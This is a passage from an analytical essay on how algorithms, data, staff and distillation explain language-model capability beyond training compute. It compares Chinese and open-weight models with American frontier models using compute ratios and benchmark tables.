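The factors can't simply be multiplied, because Reflection and Moonshot measured loss while the other two measured benchmark scores. The data baselines were also mostly good, so the advantage over the raw web pages of 2020 would be larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of about threefold for better data sets. Some of the know-how is specific. For example, Reflection found that a common set of web filters would have discarded 80% to 88% of the technical text it kept.

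Nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at how this 600-fold saving breaks down: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware and 8-fold from data. The author, who has no experience of training language models, didn't measure these numbers but chose them to show that such a division is possible.

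The work of Gundlach and colleagues doesn't refute Millidge, because it measures loss and he is mainly concerned with benchmarks. They traced a 6,930-fold saving to specific algorithms, out of about 22,000-fold in total. One reader of a repost of Millidge's essay noted that this seems to leave at most a factor of three for data, but doubted that conclusion because better data is especially likely to improve performance on practical tasks. A coauthor added that they don't claim data makes up the remainder. If the benefit of better data is mostly on benchmarks, though, some of it may be the test preparation discussed earlier.

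Epoch AI thinks that both data and methods that improve with scale are important, but isn't sure their effects are large enough to explain the residual. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. But capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that improve with scale.

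### Olmo 3 and a sixth of the tokens

One of the best-documented cases is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that releases its training data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B in performance with about a sixth of the training tokens. Because the two models are the same size, Olmo 3 used about a sixth of the pre-training compute.

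The results described as "close" vary widely by benchmark. The updated version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen3 on 7 of the 16 benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues list. It scored 78% to Qwen3's 71% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 68% to 37% on IFBench, a test of following instructions. But it trailed Qwen3 on GPQA, 57.5% to 67.3%.

The science result is about what compute alone would predict. If Epoch AI's slope of 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute holds for these models, a sixfold difference implies a gap of 9.3 points, and the actual gap was 9.8. Olmo 3.1 was therefore no more efficient than Qwen3 on GPQA, although it looked at least six times as efficient on mathematics. Its developers' choice of data and post-training is a plausible reason why the science and mathematics results differ, but comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of data from that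 of post-training.

The sixfold figure also omits the compute that produced some of the data. Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. Training the original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 56 days, or about 1.4 million H100-hours. If the synthetic data took the equivalent of another 2 million H100-hours, counting them would reduce the sixfold advantage to about 2.4-fold. The conversion is rough because the team used different chips to generate some of the synthetic data, and a fair comparison would also have to count the compute behind Alibaba's synthetic data.

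### Staff: pay, training and movement between laboratories

Skilled researchers may be the reason a developer has good algorithms and data, so an analyst can't add staff to those two as a separate explanation. The available evidence shows who works where, but doesn't measure how much those people add to model capability.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, while nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions. This shows that DeepSeek could recruit a strong team mostly from within China, but not whether that team was better or worse than OpenAI's.

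Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American figure is about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho suspects that this helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and he concludes that the companies with the most compute probably have the best staff. Lambert, however, thinks that Chinese and American laboratories have similar access to talent. The pay gap can't show which of them is right, because pay depends on how many rich companies compete for the same researchers as well as on how good those researchers are.

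Researchers also carry knowledge between employers. Some move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, and others leave universities and smaller laboratories for the largest companies. The net effect on a developer's residual could be positive or negative.

None of these figures comes from a study that relates staff to residuals. An analyst could test the relationship by following researchers who change employers and checking whether the new employer's later models are further above the curve than those of similar companies. But a company that hires a famous researcher has often just raised money for chips and data as well, so the researcher's effect would be hard to separate from other changes. The 41-fold spread among models from the same developers, in the regression on 809 models, also suggests that the average quality of a company's staff leaves much of the variation unexplained.

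### What a student model can learn from a teacher

In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal all those probabilities, so a competitor usually trains on the text the model generates, which most people now also call distillation.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much the text can transfer. The company fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model, R1. At 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute that Alibaba had used to train the original. Ho gives these results:

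| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach the same MATH score. He warns against relying on either figure because they differ so much. The two smallest distilled models started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had built for mathematics, which probably helped them on MATH.

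Distillation raised the scores of small and large models alike, but the larger students still did much better. From the smallest student to the largest, scores rose by 0.87 log-odds per tenfold increase in size on MATH, 1.4 on AIME and 1.5 on GPQA after correction for guessing. If Alibaba trained all four on similar numbers of tokens, these are also slopes on pre-training compute. All three are steeper than the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. The tests differ, so the slopes aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that distillation makes compute unimportant.

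### The teacher's missing compute

A distilled model looks efficient partly because the database records only the student's compute. Let S be the student's training compute, T the teacher's, and w the share of T that the analyst decides to count. If the student's compute factor is M when the analyst counts only S, the full factor is

M × S / (S + w · T)

DistilBERT's apparent efficiency depends on how much of its teacher's compute is counted. Its own training used 3% as much compute as its teacher's, so when counted alone it looks about 33 times as efficient. Including all of the teacher's compute brings the total to 103%, for slightly worse performance. If ten students share the teacher's compute equally, each student's total is 13%, and each looks about eight times as efficient as the teacher.

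Generating the text takes much less compute than training the teacher. Lambert estimates that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters would need 6 × 10²² to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate that many tokens, or 2% to 5% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. Whether distillation adds much to total compute therefore depends almost entirely on whether the analyst counts the teacher's training.

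Neither choice of w answers the causal question of how well the student would have done without the teacher. In their work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping distilled models from their analysis of compute. But an analyst can exclude only the models known to be distilled. If some companies distill in secret, their models stay in the sample, and the models' residuals will look like evidence of better algorithms.

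### The accusations of 2026

American companies and agencies argued for much of 2026 that this had happened. In February, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of taking capabilities from American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

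| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concludes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it does not report how much the copied outputs improved any Chinese model. It uses the conclusion to argue for export controls, which it already supported.

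Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation in April. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft* described a State Department effort to warn other governments. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless.

The most detailed government document came in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as groundless.

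The dates in the agencies' list weaken the point about DeepSeek's cost. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, and many of the American models that the agencies list as teachers for R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out well after that. These models could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the version the figure covers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clearest candidates for that version.

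Distillation from competitors also happens outside China. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes court testimony in which Elon Musk, asked whether xAI had distilled from OpenAI, answered "Partly." Adjusting only Chinese models for distillation would therefore bias the comparison.

### How much the copied outputs contribute

Lambert accepts that distillation helps but doubts that it explains most of what Chinese models can do. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude had a negligible effect, but that the much larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could have meaningfully improved post-training. At his assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. That is not far below the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distill R1, so the volume alone doesn't prove that the effect was negligible. A better argument is that DeepSeek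 already had a strong reasoning model and so had less to learn from Claude. Anthropic also counted only the use it detected, and only of its own models.

Lambert mainly argues that another company's outputs can't replace reinforcement learning. Copied text is most useful for giving a model an initial grasp of a new kind of task, but the model then has to improve by generating its own attempts and learning from the results. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He also thinks that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Moonshot's Kimi K3, whereas the three agencies claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is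 right.

This later stage has become much larger. All post-training took 0.2% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3. For Reflection's Beam, the main reinforcement learning run alone used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pre-training: it took four weeks on about 10,500 chips, while pre-training took less than four weeks on 6,144 chips of the same type. A company that copies outputs today still has to pay for most of this later stage.

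A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also use models to write large numbers of practice tasks. Lambert thinks such grading happened on too small a scale to matter much.

Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, reaches a conclusion similar to Lambert's. He points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. He also argues that American companies distill from people, by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could do the same at home. He thinks Chinese companies copy models because it is cheaper, and says his own company, Zyphra, also copies models.

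If an analyst adds a teacher model's compute to a Chinese model's total but adds nothing for the expert work behind an American model, the Chinese developer will look less efficient because it got the same kind of training material from a model instead of from human experts. There is no natural way to count a physicist's working hours as training compute.

The best test would be to train two models with the same recipe and compute, one on frontier models' outputs and the other on answers from the developer's own models or from people. Outsiders could also look for natural experiments. If an American company cut off a group of accounts on a known date and knew which developer was behind them, an analyst could check whether that developer's next models fell relative to the curve while similar developers' models didn't. However, the developer might switch to another teacher model, which would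 hide the effect.

### Ho's three routes for developers with less compute

Ho combines these explanations in his April 2026 essay, which asks how a company with a tenth of the frontier laboratories' compute could compete with them. It could find better algorithms and data, copy other laboratories' innovations, or use their models' outputs. His main condition is that a method has to help that company more than it helps the leaders. For example, a new algorithm that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

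Ho doubts that innovation meets this condition. Scarcity may push small developers to try riskier ideas, but testing ideas takes compute, and OpenAI and Google produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He concedes that these discoveries may not have required much compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also made useful advances, so Ho mainly argues that they don't innovate faster overall.

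Copying innovations is clearly possible. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a similar system within about seven months. Ho estimates that the team used about half as much compute, but its system scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Large companies can copy published work just as easily, as Reflection did with DeepSeek's design. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research themselves.

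The remaining explanation is distillation, which Ho weakly guesses could reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Apart from the models distilled from R1, his examples are Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. Olmo 3 used a sixth as many tokens, which he treats as an upper limit on the saving from distillation there. The mini models appear to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller models often know fewer facts.

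Neither example gives a firm limit. Ho says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but its developers claim only to have narrowed the gap to Qwen3, and on GPQA its efficiency advantage disappears. But the full benefit of learning from other models could also be greater than sixfold. By Millidge's account, Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic data too, so the comparison would then be between two models that both learned from other models. The mini models show a saving in parameters, which equals a saving in compute only if both models trained on the same number of tokens.

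Distillation may also only partly meet Ho's condition. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models, so both they and companies with less compute benefit from the technique. The companies with less compute still have an advantage because someone else paid to train the teacher model.

Comparing each route separately with the tenfold gap is the weakest step, because compute factors multiply. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four and everything else gave a 2.5-fold advantage, together they would close the gap. The table shows how much of the gap would remain if distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three or six, depending on which side the other two routes favor.

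| Saving from distillation | Other routes favor the leaders twofold | Other routes favor neither side | Other routes favor the followers twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.7-fold gap | 3.3-fold gap | 1.7-fold gap |
| 6 times | 3.3-fold gap | 1.7-fold gap | No gap |

Ho's conclusion holds in every case but one, and he thinks the other routes probably favor the leaders if they favor anyone. But the evidence for that is a list of famous inventions and some salaries. A twofold difference is also small here. Muon alone reduces training compute by nearly that factor, so a few methods that only one side had would be enough to move the result from one column to the next.

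## Testing the prediction on Chinese and open-weight models

If training compute alone determined capability, the ratio between two developers' compute would predict the gap between their models. Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models are a good test because they usually have much less compute than the leading American companies.

### From a compute ratio to a predicted gap

Suppose the leading model used R times as much training compute as the follower. Writing the regression equation for each model and subtracting one from the other gives

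leader's result − follower's result = b · log₁₀(R) + leader's residual − follower's residual

The predicted capability gap is b · log₁₀(R). If the actual gap is smaller, the follower used its compute more efficiently than the leader. If the follower was released later, it also benefited from shared progress, and the analyst has to allow for that.

If a leader scores 80% on MMLU-Pro (1.39 log-odds), a follower with a tenth of the compute should score 65% (0.60 log-odds), based on the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for all their models. The 95% confidence interval for that slope gives a range of 55% to 73%. With their slope of 0.47 for major developers' larger models, the follower should score 71%.

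These predictions are for an average follower, and individual models vary widely around that average. In the 809-model data, residuals for the major developers' models have a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds, so the difference between two residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Even if the slope is exactly 0.79, a follower with a tenth of the compute could plausibly score anywhere from 31% to 88%, and about one in eight would outscore the leader. Comparing a single pair of models therefore can't confirm or refute the prediction.

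In the work of Ho and colleagues, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute within the Llama families and by about 12 across all models. Two models with a tenfold difference in compute should therefore differ by 9 to 12 points.

### Which compute to count

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3.5-fold to more than 100-fold, mainly because they count different things. The narrowest count covers the training of individual models. In January 2025, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the models with the most training compute in China and in the rest of the world. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold a year for the others. Growing 2.9-fold a year, the Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the level of the others, which implies that the others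 used about 8 times (2.9²) as much compute. An alternative fit gives a ratio of about 6.5.

Company budgets give larger ratios. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used filings that MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) made before listing in Hong Kong. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion in 2024, 35 times MiniMax's total and 23 times Z.ai's.

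Most of that money paid for experiments and other research. To find the share that went to the final training runs of released models, Denain and Wu estimated the chip-hours each model needed and multiplied them by a rental price. A model with 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, such as Z.ai's GLM-4.7, would take about 4.9 million hours on H800 chips at 25% utilization, or about $10 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. By these estimates, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 18 times as much as Z.ai. Without MiniMax's video models, its share would fall to 12.2%, and OpenAI's spending on final runs would be 28 times MiniMax's.

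The Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts American compute capacity at about seven times China's, compared with Parrack's nine. Counting only chip production gives a far larger ratio. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000. But Chinese companies also buy and rent Nvidia chips, so they can use more compute than Huawei's chips provide.

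| Compute counted | American advantage | Predicted ECI gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 times | 5 to 7 points |
| Training compute of the largest models, January 2025 | 6.5 to 8 times | 7 to 11 points |
| All compute in each country | 7 to 9 times | 8 to 11 points |
| Final runs, OpenAI against MiniMax or Z.ai | 15 to 18 times | 11 to 15 points |
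| All research compute, OpenAI against MiniMax or Z.ai | 23 to 35 times | 12 to 19 points |
| Chip production, United States against Huawei | 43 to 111 times | 15 to 25 points |

An analyst could explain almost any gap by choosing freely from this table. The slope describes how scores change with the training compute of individual models, so the ratio must also come from individual models.

### Pairs of models with compute estimates

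Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, a tenfold difference. R1 scores 139.3 on the ECI, so o1 should score 148 to 151. For that prediction to hold, o1 would have to be more capable than its successor, o3, which scores 146.8 in the same data.

The tenfold ratio is doubtful. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. Epoch AI has also estimated GPT-4o's compute from the model's benchmark scores, so if the figure for o1 relies on that estimate, the test is partly circular.

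The next table uses pairs for which Epoch AI lists both numbers. The scores in the first two rows come from its data on American and Chinese models, and the rest come from its more recent data on open and closed models. The last column is the compute ratio divided by the ratio that would explain the actual gap. All the results are new calculations.

| Follower | Leader | Compute ratio | Predicted gap | Actual gap | Follower's apparent efficiency advantage |
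|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 | 8 to 11 | 2.3 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 100 | 18 to 24 | 2.2 | about 60 times |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 100 | 18 to 24 | 1.6 | about 70 times |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14 | 10 to 14 | 4.2 | 5 to 6 times |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13 | 10 to 14 | 9.2 | 1 to 2 times |
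| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 | 10 to 13 | 1.8 | 7 to 8 times |

In every pair with a Chinese follower, the actual gap is much smaller than the predicted one. The comparison between R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably the cleanest, because both can reason, they came out a month apart, and neither compute estimate relies mainly on benchmark scores. Part of Kimi K2.5's advantage comes from its release almost six months after GPT-5. If shared progress is 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, those months account for a factor of 1.8 to 3, which leaves Kimi K2.5 about 2.4 to 4.5 times as efficient as GPT-5.

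Errors in the compute estimates could still produce advantages of this size. Epoch AI's confidence labels imply that its estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 for R1 and a factor of 10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ratio between the two could be wrong by a factor of about 13. The estimate for GPT-5 is even less certain, and three of the six pairs depend on it. If GPT-5 used a fifth as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, Qwen's advantage would nearly disappear, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would look two to four times less efficient than GPT-5.

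The two Grok models stand out for a different reason. Epoch AI considers both inefficient for their size, and comparisons with other American models support this. Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, but scores three points lower. Grok 4 took almost eight times as much as GPT-5, released a month later, and also scores about three points lower. With that much more compute, each Grok model should have been roughly 8 to 12 points ahead. Epoch AI tested Claude with extended reasoning, which may explain part of its lead over Grok 3. The two Grok models also share an underlying model, so they aren't independent examples.

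The compute ratio can therefore predict capability badly even between two companies in the same country. China may have similar cases, since Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is also inefficient. A table of China's best-known models tends to leave out inefficient ones, which makes Chinese developers look more efficient than they are on average.

### How far behind the best models are

Many leading American models are missing from the table because nobody outside their companies has a usable estimate of their compute. Researchers can still compare the capability of closed and open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight ECI points, or four months, since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September.

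Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much the result depends on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. It bounded the lag by finding the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3 and counting the months since each came out. It also fitted trend lines to each country's best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between the first closed model to reach a score and the release of the open model's weights.

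| Measure | Kimi K3 compared with the best American or closed models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| The same index, from trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 95 days behind |
| ECI, preliminary estimate (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| ECI, from trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months behind |
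| British and American government cyber tests | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% |

The mix of tests explains much of the disagreement. By scaling01's count, tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. It is much weaker on FrontierMath, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own list, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

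Cybersecurity produced the largest gap. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests by the British and American governments' AI evaluation bodies, including one in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The scores in the table come from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). If these tests had the same slope as MMLU-Pro, a model with a tenth of the American models' compute should have scored 59% to 67%. Kimi K3's 32.2% would correspond to a compute ratio of at least 260. That ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody has measured the slope for these tests, but the result shows that a model can be slightly behind on a general index and very far behind in a particular field.

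The measured lag also depends on the date used. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's method. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Measuring on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, would have given a lag of 52 days.

Even two indexes from the same company can rank the same models differently. On the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Fable 5.1 scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

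Converting points into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI compares its average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, but Epoch AI reports a lag of only four months for the same number of points. Progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, so the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months.

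Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using the same benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark reflects what models could do when its designers wrote it and may not distinguish between models that are much older or newer.

All of these measures also count only released models. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161 and projects from the country trends that a Chinese model will reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. This forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one of about five months because it measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, rather than how long ago the leader was at the follower's. It is also a forecast,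 and using scaling01's trends for individual Chinese companies shortens it to a little under nine months.

Forecasts of whether the gap will close depend just as much on the measure. In scaling01's trends, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

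### Whether Chinese developers are more efficient

The 809-model regression compares the two countries more broadly than a few pairs can. Its compute factors, relative to small developers, range from 2.3 to 23 for the three Chinese developers and from 5 to 61 for the seven American ones. Averaging the developer effects within each country gives a compute factor of about 7 for China and 15 for the United States, so the American developers look about twice as efficient.

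The data can't establish even the direction of that difference. If the errors in the developer effects were independent, the 95% interval for the American advantage would run from 0.6 to 7, where anything below 1 favors China. The true interval is probably wider, because an error in the slope would move OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. The result also changes with the choice of developers and models, as these new calculations show:

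| Developers and models compared | American efficiency divided by Chinese efficiency |
|---|---|
| All ten major developers | 2.0 |
| The same, with DeepSeek's factor corrected to about 10 | 1.2 |
| Without Nvidia and Microsoft | 1.1 |
| Larger models only, without Nvidia | 3.3 |
| Larger models only, with Nvidia | 0.6 |

The second row uses the earlier rough correction for DeepSeek's overstated compute. The last two rows use the regression on major developers' larger models, in which Nvidia does far worse than any other developer. Including that one company reverses the ranking of the two countries.

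The factors also vary much more within each country than between the two countries. Those for 01.AI and DeepSeek differ tenfold, as do those for Microsoft and Meta. Whether a developer is Chinese is therefore a poor predictor of how well it uses compute.

This result seems to conflict with the Chinese models' roughly fivefold advantage in the pairs. But the regression data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, while most of the Chinese models in the pairs are reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026. Chinese developers may have become more efficient in that time, perhaps partly through distillation. Or the fivefold advantage may come from wrong compute estimates and from choosing China's most successful models.

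### Separating nationality from openness

Comparing Chinese models with American ones is now nearly the same as comparing open models with closed ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists important open-weight releases by year. Its 2023 entries are all from Meta and the French company Mistral, while those from February to August 2026 are all from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. A chart of the gap between open and closed models over those years therefore compares American closed laboratories with Meta and Mistral at the start and with Chinese companies at the end.

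To separate the two effects, an analyst would add two terms to the regression:

capability = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + date effect + γ · Chinese + δ · open + residual

Here "Chinese" is 1 for a model from a Chinese developer and 0 otherwise, and "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 otherwise. If every Chinese model were open and every American model closed, the two variables would be identical and the regression could estimate only γ + δ. The analyst therefore needs American open-weight models and Chinese closed ones.

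Four models from July to September 2025 cover all the combinations. The last column shows each score adjusted to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using a slope of ten ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Model | Country and access | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | ECI at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | American, closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | American, open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 | 141 |
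| Qwen3-Max | Chinese, closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 | 140 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Chinese, open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 | 146 |

Before the adjustment, the open model is nine points behind the closed one in the United States but slightly ahead in China. At equal compute, three of the four models are within about two points of each other, and Qwen3-235B-A22B scores higher. It has an advantage over Qwen3-Max unrelated to openness, because Epoch AI tested a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Max.

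The training compute estimate for gpt-oss-120b is also uncertain. Epoch AI rates it as confident, but it is five times the 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP calculated earlier from active parameters and a reported token count. With the lower figure, gpt-oss-120b would score about 148 at equal compute, and the American open model would look more efficient than the Chinese one, Qwen3-235B-A22B, instead of less.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't itself make the model weaker. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, and Alibaba released the closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scores 150.2. Their intervals overlap. A gap between open and closed models mostly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights, and those choices change. Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently kept more of its models closed.

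Amazon's Ergo is the newest large American open-weight model. Raschka found that it was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American developers generally had an advantage and openness were the only handicap, Ergo should have been ahead of Kimi. But the comparison can't show which developer was more efficient without an estimate of how much compute each model used.

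### The case for compute as a sufficient explanation

A lag of only months may sound too short for developers with a tenth of the compute, but it is close to what compute alone would predict. Suppose the leader's training compute grows G-fold a year, and shared progress makes each unit of compute P times as effective each year. The leader's effective compute then grows G · P-fold a year. A follower with the same methods and 1/R of the compute is level with the leader's position

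lag in years = log₁₀(R) / (log₁₀(G) + log₁₀(P))

ago. The table uses Epoch AI's 4.8-fold growth in training compute outside China for G.

| Shared progress per year | Lag with 3.5 times less compute | Lag with 10 times less | Lag with 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3.5-fold | 5.3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 3.9 months | 7 months | 14 months |
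| 50-fold | 2.7 months | 5 months | 10 months |

With Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold progress a year, a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of seven months. Epoch AI found the same average lag for Chinese models since 2023, though individual gaps ranged from 4 to 14 months. The more recent four-month lag of open-weight models fits a compute ratio of 3.5, which is Parrack's figure for leading laboratories. Both lags can be explained without assuming that Chinese developers are unusually efficient.

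The exact match is partly luck, because shared progress is so uncertain. The most capable models also have not always used the most training compute, so G may be too high. If the leader's compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the predicted lag for a tenfold gap would be ten months instead of seven.

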